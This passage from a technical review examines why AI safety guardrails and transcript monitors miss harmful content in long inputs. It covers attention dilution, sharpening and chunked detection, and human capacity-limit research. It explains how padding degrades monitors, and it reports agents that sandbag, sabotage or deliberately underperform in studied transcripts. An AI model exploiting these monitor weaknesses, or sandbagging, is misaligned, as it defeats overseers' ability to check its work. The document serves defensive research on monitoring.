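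To find such heads, Chen and colleagues divided the average weight per harmful token by the average weight per filler token. This ratio is e^*g* in the formula above. They selected the 5% of heads with the highest ratios across all eight lengths. Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the network.

Attention to the harmful text was concentrated in a few heads. At 256 words, the 5% of heads that gave it the most weight accounted for 28% to 52% of the total. If these heads had kept their weight as the input grew, while the others lost theirs in proportion to length, they would have accounted for nearly all of the total at 32,768 words. They accounted for only 34% to 51%, so many other heads must also give harmful text disproportionate weight, though less strongly.

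Safety training seems to strengthen existing heads. The researchers compared each guardrail with the general model it was built from and found that the heads ranked in a similar order in both. At the longest length, the guardrails' top heads gave the harmful text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much weight as the general models' top heads, but still only 3% to 15% of their attention.

### Changing the attention weights

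Chen and colleagues also ran an intervention to test whether the lost attention caused the misses, since correlations cannot establish this. They used harmful inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, of which the six guardrails caught an average of 47.8%.

In the first experiment, hiding all the filler from the model and leaving only the harmful text and the instructions visible raised the hit rate to 70.2%. Hiding the harmful text instead and leaving an equal amount of filler visible lowered it to 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore doesn't help unless the harmful part remains visible.

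The 24% is also a reason to treat the other figures with caution. These inputs counted as harmful, but the harm was hidden from the guardrails, so each "unsafe" verdict was in effect a false alarm. Some of the original 47.8% may also have been correct only by luck. Hiding text may itself have disturbed the models, as it did in Liu's masking experiment.

In the second experiment, the researchers left everything visible. In the selected 5% of heads, they multiplied the last token's attention weight on the harmful text, then rescaled each head's weights to add up to one.

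| Multiplier | Change in hit rate, selected heads |
|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 points |
| 4 | +3.8 points |
| 8 | +6.4 points |

The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered the hit rate by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The hit rate rose steadily with the multiplier in all six guardrails, which is the study's best evidence that attention to harmful text affects the verdict.

However, the random heads are not an ideal control, because they probably gave the harmful text so little weight to begin with that multiplying it by eight would still leave it small. Heads that matched the selected ones in weight but not in selectivity would have been a better comparison.

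The strongest amplification also recovered only 6.4 points, compared with 22 from hiding the filler. The amplification may have been too weak. Multiplying the weight by 8 is equivalent to adding ln 8, or about 2.1, to the score advantage, but offsetting a 128-fold increase in filler takes about 4.9. The change also affected only one token's attention, in one head out of twenty. Alternatively, most of the damage may occur elsewhere. Filler can change how the model represents the harmful passage itself, for example by making it look like a quotation in an article, and extra weight at the last token would not undo that.

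### Sharpening attention without knowing where the harm is

An operator can't amplify attention to a harmful passage without knowing where it is. Chen and colleagues therefore tried temperature sharpening, which divides all of a head's scores by a number τ below 1, so an advantage of *g* becomes *g*/τ. In the earlier example with 32,000 benign tokens, setting τ to 0.5 doubles the advantage from 3 to 6 and raises the harmful text's share from 3% to 39%.

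Sharpening shifts attention weight toward the tokens that already score highest, so it makes the problem worse in heads where benign tokens outscore harmful ones. Gao and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B without selecting particular heads, and accuracy fell regardless of the proportion of related passages. They attribute the drop to the model having learned to work at a temperature of 1. Chen and colleagues sharpened only the most selective 1%, 5% or 10% of heads, and the 10% setting with τ = 0.5 gave the best results for most input lengths.

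At 32,768 words, sharpening with this setting raised the average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall for harmful inputs) from 40.2 to 56.2. The unmodified guardrails averaged 82.7 at 256 words, so sharpening recovered a little over a third of the loss.

In the version meant for deployment, a guardrail first classifies the input normally. An "unsafe" verdict is final. Otherwise, the guardrail usually classifies the input again with sharpened attention heads, using settings chosen for the input's length and for whether the text is a prompt or a response. On inputs not used for tuning, average F1 rose from 64.9 to 76.4, and the false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. The published averages imply that the hit rate rose from a little under 60% to about 75%. That would raise *d′* by roughly 0.3, so sharpening appears to do more than lower the threshold.

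Part of this gain may come from better-formatted answers. The average improvement was 12.6 points across five test sets, including padded attacks. The two NemotronGuard models gained 27 to 28 points, while PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained less than 2. Both NemotronGuard models had often given unreadable answers to long inputs, and unreadable answers count as wrong.

The false-alarm rate even fell on two of the test sets. Changing verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe" cannot lower that rate, so the most likely explanation is that the second reading gave a readable "safe" verdict where the first had produced nothing usable.

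### Does lost attention cause the misses?

The partial correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The 48 data points come from six guardrails, so they are not independent. Controlling for length does not remove differences between guardrails, so a better-trained one could have both higher attention to harm and a higher hit rate without one causing the other. The strongest correlation, between margin and hit rate, follows almost by definition, because a guardrail flags an input when its margin is positive. Chen and colleagues describe the result as "mediation consistency, not strict causality".

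They also measured attention and margins only on harmful inputs. If the margin shrank just as much on harmless inputs, the guardrails were becoming less likely to flag any input, and their ability to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones may not have changed.

The results for inputs made of copies are also hard to explain by dilution. Attention to harmful text rose with length, yet the average hit rate over thirteen configurations fell by 17.9 points. The six guardrails in the attention analysis may have declined less than the others, but something other than dilution must have reduced detection in at least some of them.

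Du and colleagues found that models given long inputs could still copy out problems they no longer solved. This is the main evidence that a long input can lower performance without taking attention from the relevant text. The gap between copying and solving was widest when Llama-3.1-8B had to add up three of 50 listed numbers. Adding about 7,000 tokens of essays lowered its accuracy, which had been 96%, by 59 points, but lowered its success at copying by only 8 points.

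However, copying may be a poor test of attention. The model can use each copied word to find the next, which probably gives the right token a far higher attention score than the others. Adding numbers or judging a passage provides no such cue, so attention could fail at these tasks while copying still works.

Their more direct experiment masked the filler, which sets *N* to zero in the formula, so the filler got no weight and could not dilute the weight on other text. Even so, 30,000 masked tokens lowered Llama's score on coding problems by 50 points, compared with 19 points for visible blank space. Liu repeated the masking test on two other models with multiple-choice questions and found losses of 11 to 18 points.

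The effect is real, but its cause is unclear. The experiment shows that a decline can occur without competition from filler, but it doesn't rule out an effect on attention. Models use position numbers to compute attention scores, and masking leaves a gap in these numbers that could lower the relevant text's advantage.

Attention weight is also an imperfect measure of the information a model uses. A head passes on a vector of numbers from each token, and a large weight on that vector has no effect if later layers don't use it. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) tested how much of the attention mattered by keeping only the highest-weighted tokens in every head and measuring how much worse the model's answers became. They kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background. In all four models, the fact's tokens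 lost weight and fell in the ranking. Several models then needed many more tokens to preserve the answer, but the effect was weaker and less regular in the Qwen model.

A stronger test of the causal claim would restore the harmful passage's share of attention in every head to its level in a short text, and do the same for the labelled passage in harmless inputs. If the detection rate recovered and false alarms did not rise, lost attention would explain most of the failure. If both rose, the intervention would only have made the guardrail more likely to answer "unsafe". If neither changed much, researchers would have to examine how the filler changes the guardrail's representation of the passage.

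Mudarisov and colleagues also compared tokens in pairs. In every model, as background grew, a given background token became less likely to outrank a token of the supporting fact. At least in these models, then, attention did not become worse at separating relevant from irrelevant tokens within a pair. The fact still dropped in the ranking because there were many more background tokens.

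## Capacity limits: what they are and how to test a detector for one

A detector can lose a lot of accuracy on long inputs without having a capacity limit as psychologists define it. Attention looks like a limited resource because each attention head distributes a fixed total weight, but psychologists' definitions of capacity are more exact than that.

### Unlimited, limited, fixed and serial

*Workload capacity spaces* (Townsend and Eidels, 2011) uses "capacity" for how a system's processing speed changes as it gets more to process. Engineers use the word differently, for the number of bits a channel can carry per second, and memory researchers use it for the number of items a person can hold in mind. The paper's meaning also works for accuracy, where capacity describes how each item's *d′* changes when other items need processing too.

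Under unlimited capacity, each item keeps the *d′* it would have alone. Under limited capacity, *d′* per item falls as items are added. Fixed capacity is a version of limited capacity with an exact rate of decline. Suppose the system can take *S* noisy samples of a display before it disappears, and divides them equally among *n* items. Each item gets *S*/*n* samples, and the average of that many samples has noise proportional to √(*n*/*S*). Therefore

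*d′* per item = *d′* alone / √*n*

An item with a *d′* of 2.5 alone has a *d′* of 1.25 among 4 items and 0.63 among 16.

A serial system processes items one at a time, so if the display disappears early, it has processed some items fully and the others not at all. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that such a system has limited capacity for the whole set, because total time grows with every item, but unlimited capacity for individual items, because each takes the same time as it would alone.

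All of these definitions concern the evidence about each item before any rule combines it into a verdict, so the declines under the max and averaging rules are not capacity limits. The formula for the averaging rule, *d′*/√*n*, looks the same as the one for fixed capacity, but the causes differ. Averaging blends good evidence about the harmful passage with evidence about everything else, whereas fixed capacity makes the evidence about every passage poor. If a detector with fixed capacity also applies the max rule, noise from the distractors lowers its accuracy further.

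### Why response times cannot settle the matter

In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to hold a short list in memory and say whether a given item was on it. Response time rose in a straight line with the length of the list, and he concluded that people check the list one item at a time. According to Townsend, this work did much to persuade psychologists that a straight line means serial processing.

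A small calculation shows why it need not. Let each item take a random time with mean *t*, such that an unfinished item is equally likely to finish at any moment. A serial system needs *nt* on average to finish *n* items. A parallel system with unlimited capacity has to wait for the slowest item, which takes

*t*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

This comes to 2.1*t* for 4 items, 2.7*t* for 8 and 3.4*t* for 16, so the curve flattens as items are added. Sternberg's results form a straight line, which rules out this system.

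The parallel system could instead have a fixed total speed, which it divides equally among unfinished items. With eight items left, it processes each at an eighth of full speed, and the first finishes after *t* on average. It then divides its speed among the remaining seven, and the next also takes *t* on average. All eight therefore take 8*t* on average, as in the serial system. The spread of total times is also the same, so those times alone could not distinguish the two systems, however many trials were run.

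In the early 1970s Townsend and others showed that large classes of serial and parallel models can predict the same results. A flat line is still good evidence of parallel processing, but a rising straight line therefore shows only that capacity is limited in some way. Townsend complained that researchers kept treating a rising line as evidence of serial processing anyway, and that some, including Treisman, did so on grounds of simplicity. Davis (2024), in *ATLAS*, found much the same situation more than three decades later, with many experiments each year unable to show whether a slow search is serial or a noisy parallel one.

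The same caution applies to the reasoning tokens that Wick counted. Reasoning that grows in proportion to the number of actions in a transcript doesn't by itself show that the monitor checked the actions one by one.

### Five tests

Most of the better tests use accuracy. They measure how much capacity is limited more convincingly than they separate serial from parallel processing.

One method is to measure how different a target must be from the distractors for people to be right 75% of the time, and plot this threshold against set size on logarithmic axes. If people choose between two displays by the max rule, with unlimited capacity, the target needs a *d′* of 0.95 when each display has one item and about 2.1 when each has 16, which gives a slope of 0.28. *Set-size effects for sampled shapes* (Kempgens, Loffler and Orbach, 2013) gives 0.20 to 0.35 as the range that standard noise models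 predict. Fixed capacity adds 0.5 to the slope, because the difference must also grow by √*n* to restore each item's *d′*. A slope near 1 is therefore much too steep for noise alone.

Kempgens and colleagues' results show how easily factors other than a capacity limit can determine the slope. Their observers looked for one striped patch with the wrong tilt. When the other patches were all parallel, the slope was 0.02. When the patches traced the outline of a circle or a star, observers got better as patches were added, with slopes from −0.34 to −0.78, because closer spacing made the outline clearer. Patches with random tilts gave a slope of 1.1, but this version required observers to compare two patterns shown one after the other, so the loss may have arisen in memory.

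*Stimulus discriminability in visual search* (1994) tested the same prediction in a different way. It held accuracy at 80% and measured how the difference needed between target and distractors varied with display time and set size. For colour, orientation and fineness of pattern, the results departed significantly from a limited-capacity model.

A second method shows the same number of objects every time and marks the ones that matter, as Eckstein did with his black boxes. Only the number of relevant items changes, while crowding, spacing and variety stay constant. In *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects*, Moreland, Palmer and Boynton (2021) showed people two striped patches, then two more after a pause, and asked whether either had turned by 90 degrees. Coloured lines shown beforehand marked one side or both as relevant.

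Moreland and colleagues then moved the cue to the pause to find where the loss arose. People now had to see and remember both patches before learning which one mattered. If seeing or remembering two patches caused the loss, it should have remained. Most of it disappeared, so the limit seems to lie mainly in retrieving the first pair from memory or comparing it with the second.

The crossover test compares two kinds of search. In *Signal detection evidence for limited capacity in visual search*, Palmer, Fencsik and colleagues (2011) adjusted a feature search and a search for a 2 among 5s until people had the same average accuracy on both over set sizes from 1 to 8. If the max rule and one value of *d′* described each task, equal averages would imply equal accuracy at every set size. If only the search for a 2 had a capacity limit, it would have to be easier than the feature search with one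 item and harder with eight. Suppose the feature search has a *d′* of 1.85 and unlimited capacity, and the other search has a *d′* of 3.8 and fixed capacity. In a choice between two displays, both average 83% over set sizes 1 and 8, but accuracy falls from 90% to 76% in the feature search and from nearly 100% to 66% in the other.

The researchers found the crossover and describe it as a problem for "at least one class" of models without a capacity limit. That qualification is appropriate because a noise model could still produce a crossover if the noise had a different shape in the two tasks.

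Time can be informative if the experimenter controls it. Brian McElree and Marisa Carrasco did this in 1999 by having people answer the moment they heard a tone, which came at various delays after the display. Accuracy typically rises with the delay *T* along a curve of the form

*d′*(*T*) = λ(1 − e^(−β(*T* − δ)))

Here δ is when accuracy first rises above guessing, β is how fast it improves, and λ is its final level. Noise from extra distractors should mostly lower λ. Checking items one by one should also delay the whole rise. McElree and Carrasco found that larger displays lowered λ in both feature and conjunction search. Larger displays also slowed the rise in conjunction search, but by less than serial search would predict, so they concluded that both searches were parallel. *Information-Limited Parallel Processing in Difficult Heterogeneous Covert Visual Search* later used the method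 on harder searches and also found evidence for parallel processing, with unlimited capacity for most searches within a single glance.

The last test compares simultaneous with sequential presentation. In 1972, Richard Shiffrin and Gerald Gardner showed people letters either all at once or one after another, with the same exposure for each letter. People have to decide among the same number of letters in both cases, so decision noise affects both equally. If letters compete for capacity, showing them one at a time should help, but it didn't. In *Extending the simultaneous-sequential paradigm to measure perceptual capacity for features and words* (2011), Scharff, Palmer and Moore again found unlimited capacity for judging contrast, but nearly fixed capacity for sorting words into categories.

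### What people can do with two words

Recognising words is the human task closest to text detection, and a related method tests it by asking people to judge one or both of two briefly shown words. In *Evidence of Serial Processing in Visual Word Recognition* (2018), people judging the meaning of two words could recognise only one and had to guess about the other. They were also more likely to be right about one word when they were wrong about the other, as expected if they had read only one. When they judged the colour of the same words, the results were consistent with unlimited capacity.

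*Visual word recognition* (2019) used a simpler task than judging meaning, which was deciding whether a string of letters was a real word. Accuracy was 0.11 below the fixed-capacity prediction and within 0.03 of the serial prediction, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy for colour was lower than in the earlier study and close to the fixed-capacity prediction, in an experiment with different timing.

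Results often fall between the benchmarks. In *Lateralized costs of divided attention to faces* (2025), 47 people judged the sex of two faces. They did reliably better than fixed capacity predicts and reliably worse than unlimited capacity predicts. The paper presents this as support for fixed capacity, but a more literal reading is that capacity is limited, though less severely than the fixed-capacity model predicts.

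Familiar combinations can get around the limit. In *Serial processing of two words becomes parallel when they combine*, Anupindi, Eisler and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that their ten participants could recognise only one of two unrelated words. The same people could still tell well above chance whether two words formed a compound, such as "stair" and "case". Under a strict one-word limit, they would have performed at chance. This makes it more plausible that a guardrail could learn a common harmful combination as a unit, and is another reason to test familiar and new combinations separately.

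### Is "capacity" a useful idea?

Macken, Taylor and Jones (2015), in *Limitless capacity*, argue that limited capacity is an untenable explanation of short-term memory, and that performance depends on the task, the material and the person's skills. Kristjánsson and Draschkow (2021), in *Keeping it real*, accept that attention is limited but doubt that laboratory tasks show how limited it is. They cite James Gibson's experiment in which people identified a cookie cutter by touch. People were right just under half the time when it was held still against the palm, and about 95% of the time when it was turned back and forth. They also describe a task in which people tapped as many targets as they could on a tablet. There were two kinds of target, each defined by a combination of features, and under time pressure most people switched between them more often than standard theories of attention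 would allow.

Davis objects to the usual way of measuring capacity because a six-item display also differs from a one-item display in the noise from several items appearing at once, how neighbouring items interact and how widely a person must spread attention. Keeping the display constant and marking the relevant items addresses much of this objection, but not the broader worry that "capacity" may be only another name for the poor performance it is supposed to explain.

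The worry is stronger for detectors, because developers can retrain them. In Kramár and colleagues' study, the probe that took a learned weighted average missed most long attacks after training on short prompts, but very few after training on long ones. Someone who tested only the version trained on short prompts might have reported a severe capacity limit. Macken and colleagues' account, which attributes performance to skill rather than capacity, fits this case better.

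Even so, the word is useful if it refers to a measured loss relative to a stated benchmark. Townsend and Eidels use a parallel system whose channels run as fast together as alone, and they admit that this choice of benchmark is partly conventional. They call performance above the benchmark super capacity. A detector might achieve this if reading passages together helped it judge each one.

### An experiment on a detector

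The following design combines several of these tests. Each input has 64 numbered records from agent sessions, each about 128 words long, or about 8,192 words in total. A record contains a user's instruction and the action the agent took. The prompt lists *n* records to judge, where *n* is 1, 4 or 16, and tells the detector to ignore the others. Half of the inputs have a harmful record among the listed ones. The listed records, including any harmful one, appear at random positions, so length, filler and position are the same on average for every *n*.

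The detector has to follow the list. To check this, researchers would add some extra inputs with a harmful record among the unmarked ones. The correct verdict for these inputs is "safe". A guardrail that flags them as often as the other inputs is ignoring the marks, so its results can't be used to measure capacity. Many guardrails may fail this check because developers trained them to judge a whole message. For those, researchers could vary how many of the 64 passages are agent records and fill the rest with encyclopedia text. This is a weaker test because it keeps the length constant but changes the variety of the input.

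A feature target is a record whose action is harmful whatever the instruction was, such as switching off a security log. A conjunction target is a record whose action is harmful because of the instruction, such as deleting a table the agent was instructed to keep. The instruction and action are in the same record so that the detector can also score that record on its own. If they were in different records, the number of possible pairs would grow with *n* and confuse the comparison.

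Distractors should include near misses. For the feature target, these might be records in which the agent archives a log or changes its format. For the conjunction, half would contain a permitted deletion and half a prohibition that the agent obeyed. People should check the labels, but no guardrail should screen the records. The screening by Chen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring distractors, which are the ones the max rule depends on.

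Researchers would then adjust the wording of both kinds of target until the detector separates each from its own near misses equally well when it reads a single record. An AUC of about 0.96 would be suitable because it leaves room for a decline. With equal spreads, AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2), so this corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.5.

The measure throughout is the AUC, which is unaffected by a threshold that drifts with *n*. It is calculated from the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", or from a suspicion rating of 0 to 100 if a monitor gives no such scores. Moreland and colleagues and most of the word studies used the same kind of measure, building the curve from people's confidence ratings. Researchers should count unreadable answers separately.

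#### The benchmark

For every input with *n* marked records, the detector reads the same 64 records *n* more times, with only one of the *n* marked each time. Under the max rule, a detector without a capacity limit would give the original input the highest of these *n* scores. If the AUC for reading all *n* together is lower than the AUC for these maxima, the loss comes from having several relevant records at once. Length can't explain the loss, because every reading has the same length. The comparison uses the detector's real scores, so it doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed or that noise is independent.

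A further comparison would be to score each record by itself in a 128-word input. The difference between these scores and those for one marked record among 64 would show how much the surrounding text degrades detection. SafetyNIAH's main test mostly measured this effect, together with the noise from extra candidates.

#### Finding where the loss arises

In most language models, a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. If the list of marked records comes after the records, it therefore can't affect how the model encodes them. Any decline with *n* beyond the benchmark must then arise at readout, when later tokens collect the evidence. If the list comes first, the number of marked records could also affect how the model encodes them.

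To isolate encoding, the prompt would first list *n* of the 64 records, then present all 64, and then ask about only one of those listed, so the detector would not have to combine anything. If it still judges that record less well when *n* is larger, marking more records probably weakened the encoding of each, though the longer list could itself be a distraction. This corresponds to moving the cue in Moreland and colleagues' experiment, but here researchers can verify which parts of the computation stayed the same.

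Researchers could also run a version of the speed-accuracy test on a monitor that reasons. They could stop its reasoning after 0, 200, 1,000 or 5,000 tokens, ask for a rating, and fit McElree and Carrasco's curve for each *n*. A delay that grows in proportion to *n* would suggest that the monitor checks one record at a time. Its written reasoning could support or undermine that interpretation.

#### How many inputs

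Moreland and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 11 people to detect a two-point effect, because the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They tested 12 people, each of whom completed 1,920 low-contrast trials in most experiments. Detectors vary far more, with losses in SafetyNIAH ranging from 15 to 86 points. An average over a dozen detectors would therefore be a poor estimate of any one detector's loss, so each needs to be tested on enough inputs to measure its own.

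With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs at each *n*, an AUC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.009. Joint reading and the benchmark use the same inputs. If the two methods' errors correlate at 0.5, which a pilot study should check, the experiment would have about a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. It would need 46,000 readings, or roughly half a billion tokens, for each kind of target. Some inputs will have to share records, so the error bars should come from resampling whole source sessions.

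### What each account predicts

The table assumes independent noise and a *d′* of 2.5 for a single record, so every account starts from an AUC of 0.96 with one marked record.

| Account | AUC, 4 marked | AUC, 16 marked | Joint reading against the benchmark | Later question about one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited capacity, max rule | 0.91 | 0.82 | Equal | As good as alone |
| The same, with a threshold that rises with *n* | 0.91 | 0.82 | Equal | As good as alone |
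| Unlimited capacity, averaging rule | 0.81 | 0.67 | Below | As good as alone |
| Fixed capacity, max rule | 0.70 | 0.53 | Below | Worse as *n* grows |
| Serial, stops after four records | 0.91 | 0.60 | Below once *n* exceeds 4 | Good for some records, a guess for the rest |
| Limit only on combining parts | 0.91 for features, lower for conjunctions | 0.82 for features, lower for conjunctions | Equal for features, below for conjunctions | Worse for conjunctions only |

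A drop below the benchmark is not enough to show a capacity limit, because averaging also causes a drop. The last column distinguishes the two causes. Feature integration theory corresponds to the bottom row. Eckstein's noise model corresponds to the top row for both kinds of target, since the experiment has already matched their *d′*.

If surrounding text is the only problem, the AUC will be below 0.96 even with one marked record, and joint reading will still equal the benchmark. More than one of these accounts may apply to a real detector. For example, it might average with unequal weights and also encode conjunctions poorly.

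As a check, researchers could run the threshold test by writing a series of harmful records from subtle to blatant, measuring the *d′* of each alone, and finding the *d′* needed for an AUC of 0.75 at each *n*. When the required *d′* is plotted against *n* on logarithmic axes, the slope should be about 0.3 without a capacity limit and 0.8 with fixed capacity. Averaging should give a slope of 0.5.

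### Do detectors have capacity limits like people's?

The case for the analogy needs four premises:

1. Detection gets worse as more passages could be harmful.
2. It gets worse by more than the max-rule benchmark predicts.
3. The extra loss arises because the passages share a limited resource.
4. The loss follows the same pattern as in people.

Existing data support the first premise fairly well. SafetyNIAH and the monitor studies varied length rather than the number of candidates, but the models Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested found a smaller share of harmful sentences in longer numbered lists, where every sentence was a candidate. Ghaffari and colleagues came closer to holding length fixed. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it could mistake any other record for the right one, though it was looking up a value rather than judging harm.

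Some evidence suggests a loss beyond the benchmark. When Chen and colleagues ran six guardrails on separate chunks, with chunk sizes tuned to the input's length, average F1 at 32,768 words was 79.4, against 40.2 for whole inputs. With a gap that large, the max rule is unlikely to explain the whole loss. But F1 depends on the threshold, and screening the filler makes the max rule perform better than it otherwise would. Each chunk is also much shorter than the whole input, so some or all of the gap could be an effect of length.

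The evidence for a shared resource is weaker still. Harmful text lost attention weight as inputs grew, but restoring some of that weight recovered only a little of the lost hit rate. The average hit rate also fell on repeated harmful text, even though this text had gained attention weight in the guardrails Chen and colleagues examined.

The fourth premise is untested for harmful content, and "the same pattern as in people" is ambiguous because people's capacity limits depend on the task. People show unlimited capacity for contrast, nearly fixed capacity for faces, and what looks like a one-at-a-time limit for unrelated words. Conjunction search, which inspired the comparison, may involve no capacity limit. A guardrail that classifies its input in a single pass can hardly resemble a person reading two words, because it doesn't process one passage and then the next. Any resemblance to people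 is more likely to be a graded loss in performance across passages processed together.

#### Parallel encoding and the readout

The most serious objection to the fixed-capacity model is that a transformer has no fixed pool of samples to divide among passages. It encodes every token in parallel and computes a separate list of numbers for each, so a text twice as long gets at least twice as much computation. The numbers for the harmful passage may contain all the evidence of harm, and the model may lose that evidence only at readout, when the last token combines information from earlier tokens to produce a verdict.

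Attention weights add up to one, so giving more weight to one passage leaves less for the others. This is the usual argument for a capacity limit, but a smaller weight does no damage by itself, since later layers can scale the harmful passage's contribution back up. The damage comes from the other passages' contributions, which the head adds to the same total. In Gollapudi and colleagues' retrieval model, for example, material from wrong documents had largely replaced the right document's contribution. This is a form of averaging, which leaves the evidence about each passage intact.

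The last token's list of numbers also has a fixed length, however long the input is. This could limit performance on a task such as summarising every record. But a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" needs very little capacity, so the fixed length is unlikely to explain missed harm.

A loss at readout would still be consistent with how people perform, since Moreland and colleagues placed most of the human limit in change detection at retrieval or comparison. But it would be a different limit from the one the fixed-capacity model describes, and easier to work around. If a detector misses a harmful record among 16 but identifies it when asked about that record afterwards, it had encoded the evidence. If it also fails on the later question, and fails more often with longer lists, the objection that the loss happens at readout is wrong, and some resource used in encoding is limited.

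## Splitting the input, reminders and repeated inspection

If a detector catches a harmful passage in a short text but misses it in a long one, an operator can split the long text and run the detector on each part. People may also search crowded displays part by part.

### Searching in groups

Part of Treisman and Gelade's evidence that people check items one by one was that each extra item added about twice as much search time when the target was absent as when it was present. Pashler (1987), in *Detecting conjunctions of color and form*, pointed out that they had tested few small displays. In one of his experiments, students looked for a red O among red Ns and green Os, with 2 to 24 letters on the screen. Between 2 and 8 letters, each extra letter added 15.0 milliseconds when the target was absent and 13.7 when it was present. The ratio approached two to one only in larger displays.

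Pashler put two targets in some small displays of letters to test whether people check every letter before they answer, even after finding a target. The second target made answers 33 milliseconds faster with four letters and 49 milliseconds faster with eight, which is hard to explain if people always check every letter.

Pashler proposed that people search groups of up to about eight items. They process the items within a group in parallel, and move on to another group if they don't find the target. They have to search every group when there is no target, but only about half of them on average when there is one, so each additional group adds about half as much time when a target is present. This produces the two-to-one ratio in large displays.

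Pashler estimated from one of the average response times that moving to a new group takes 76 milliseconds. The model predicted the other three averages for large displays as 821, 926 and 1,122 milliseconds, and the actual times were 822, 938 and 1,140. Pashler did not insist on the details and called the group size of eight arbitrary. The general idea is still in use. *35+ years of the additional singleton task*, a recent review, notes that a search that looks fully parallel may be a fast search of small groups, one after another.

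### Chunked detection

Chen and colleagues ran guardrails on separate chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and flagged an input if any chunk was judged unsafe. As with temperature sharpening, the version meant for deployment rechecks an input only if the first verdict was not "unsafe". The second check uses the chunk size that worked best in tuning for inputs of that length and type (prompt or response). If no chunk size helped in tuning, the first verdict stands.

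The table gives each guardrail's average score over five test sets. The score is F1 for three of them and the hit rate for the two that contain only attacks.

| Guardrail | Whole input | With chunks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 42.7 | 82.7 | +40.0 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 39.1 | 79.0 | +40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 55.9 | 82.3 | +26.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 63.4 | 86.1 | +22.7 |
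| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.2 | 89.0 | +1.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 82.3 | 82.3 | −0.1 |
| Average | 61.8 | 83.6 | +21.8 |

Chunking raised the weaker guardrails to roughly the level of the two that already performed well, and barely changed the scores of those two. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain came from the many-shot jailbreaking prompts, where it had mostly given unreadable answers. A guardrail that flagged everything would score 100% on the two attack sets, so a higher score there doesn't by itself show better detection, but the average gain on the other three sets was also about 22 points.

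Choosing the chunk size by length and type of text made little difference. A single fixed setting averaged 82.2, close to the full procedure's 83.6. For 256-word inputs, reading the whole input worked slightly better than any chunk size.

The full procedure processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768 words. It often reads the text twice, and each chunk needs its own copy of the guardrail's instructions.

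The guardrails also flagged more harmless inputs on SafetyNIAH, where the false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The published averages imply that the hit rate rose from a little under 60% to about 85%, which would raise *d′* by roughly 0.5, a larger improvement in sensitivity than temperature sharpening achieved.

### The cost in false alarms

Chunked detection follows the max rule, so false alarms build up as chunks are added. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, its false-alarm rate for a harmless input of 64 chunks is

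1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 0.73

The operator can require more evidence before flagging a chunk, but the detector then misses more harmful chunks. The table shows this trade-off for a harmful chunk with a *d′* of 3, assuming bell curves of equal spread.

| Harmless chunks flagged | Harmless 64-chunk inputs flagged | Harmful chunks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 83% |
| 0.35% | 20% | 62% |
| 0.08% | 5% | 44% |
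| 0.03% | 2% | 34% |

An operator who wants to flag only 2% of long harmless inputs would therefore miss two thirds of the harmful chunks, even though the detector is good at telling individual harmful chunks from harmless ones.

The detector flags fewer harmless documents when its false alarms are concentrated in certain documents. Suppose three quarters of harmless documents never cause a false alarm, while the rest, on subjects such as medicine or computer security, cause one in 8% of their chunks. The average is still 2% per chunk, but the detector would flag only 25% of the harmless 64-chunk documents. These would include nearly every document on a sensitive subject, so the false alarms would almost all affect people such as doctors and security engineers.

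Chen and colleagues' results show this slower growth. With 512-word chunks, the average false-alarm rate was 14% for inputs of one chunk, 22% for eight and 35% for 64. In the one-chunk inputs, the chunk contains the labelled text, which is often designed to look harmful. If that chunk keeps its 14% rate in longer inputs, the rise to 22% implies a rate of about 1.4% for each chunk of filler. If errors at that rate were independent, the false-alarm rate for 64 chunks would be 64%, almost twice the observed 35%.

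Some of the difference may come from averaging the figures over six guardrails. If a few of them cause most of the false alarms, the average grows slowly even when each guardrail's errors are independent. Screening the filler probably also kept all these rates low.

### Chunks of agent transcripts

Chunking also helped a monitor look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In a 2026 experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, read 553 transcripts from MALT, a dataset of agent sessions from the evaluation organisation METR. It scored each transcript from 0 to 100, first after reading the whole transcript and then by taking the highest score over chunks of 20 consecutive messages. The threshold was 50 in both cases.

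Chunking caught about 93% of the missed cases in which the agent had solved only part of a problem, 86% of those in which it had imitated a weaker model and 45% of those in which it had refused to work. It helped only slightly with sabotage. Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about unnecessary aspects of the task, or any of the 17 in which it gave up early. The monitor scored these transcripts close to 0 with either method, so lowering the threshold would hardly have helped.

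A likely explanation is that chunking works when the evidence is concentrated in a few messages, although the experiment did not measure this. The transcripts had at most 150,000 tokens, far below the model's limit of a million, so that limit did not cause the full reading to fail.

Unlike the guardrails, the chunked monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 benign transcripts. Its scores were mostly near 0 or 100, so harmless chunks may rarely have come close to the threshold. The experiment used only one small monitor and one chunk size, and most of the agents were following instructions to sandbag. An agent that hides its intentions might leave less obvious evidence in any one chunk.

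### Reminders, repeated readings and training

In *Classifier context rot*, Sam Martin and Fabien Roger tried several remedies that keep earlier context available. Monitors could identify an obvious dangerous action if the transcript ended right after it, so the researchers followed every tool call (when an agent uses a piece of software) with a reminder to look for malicious actions.

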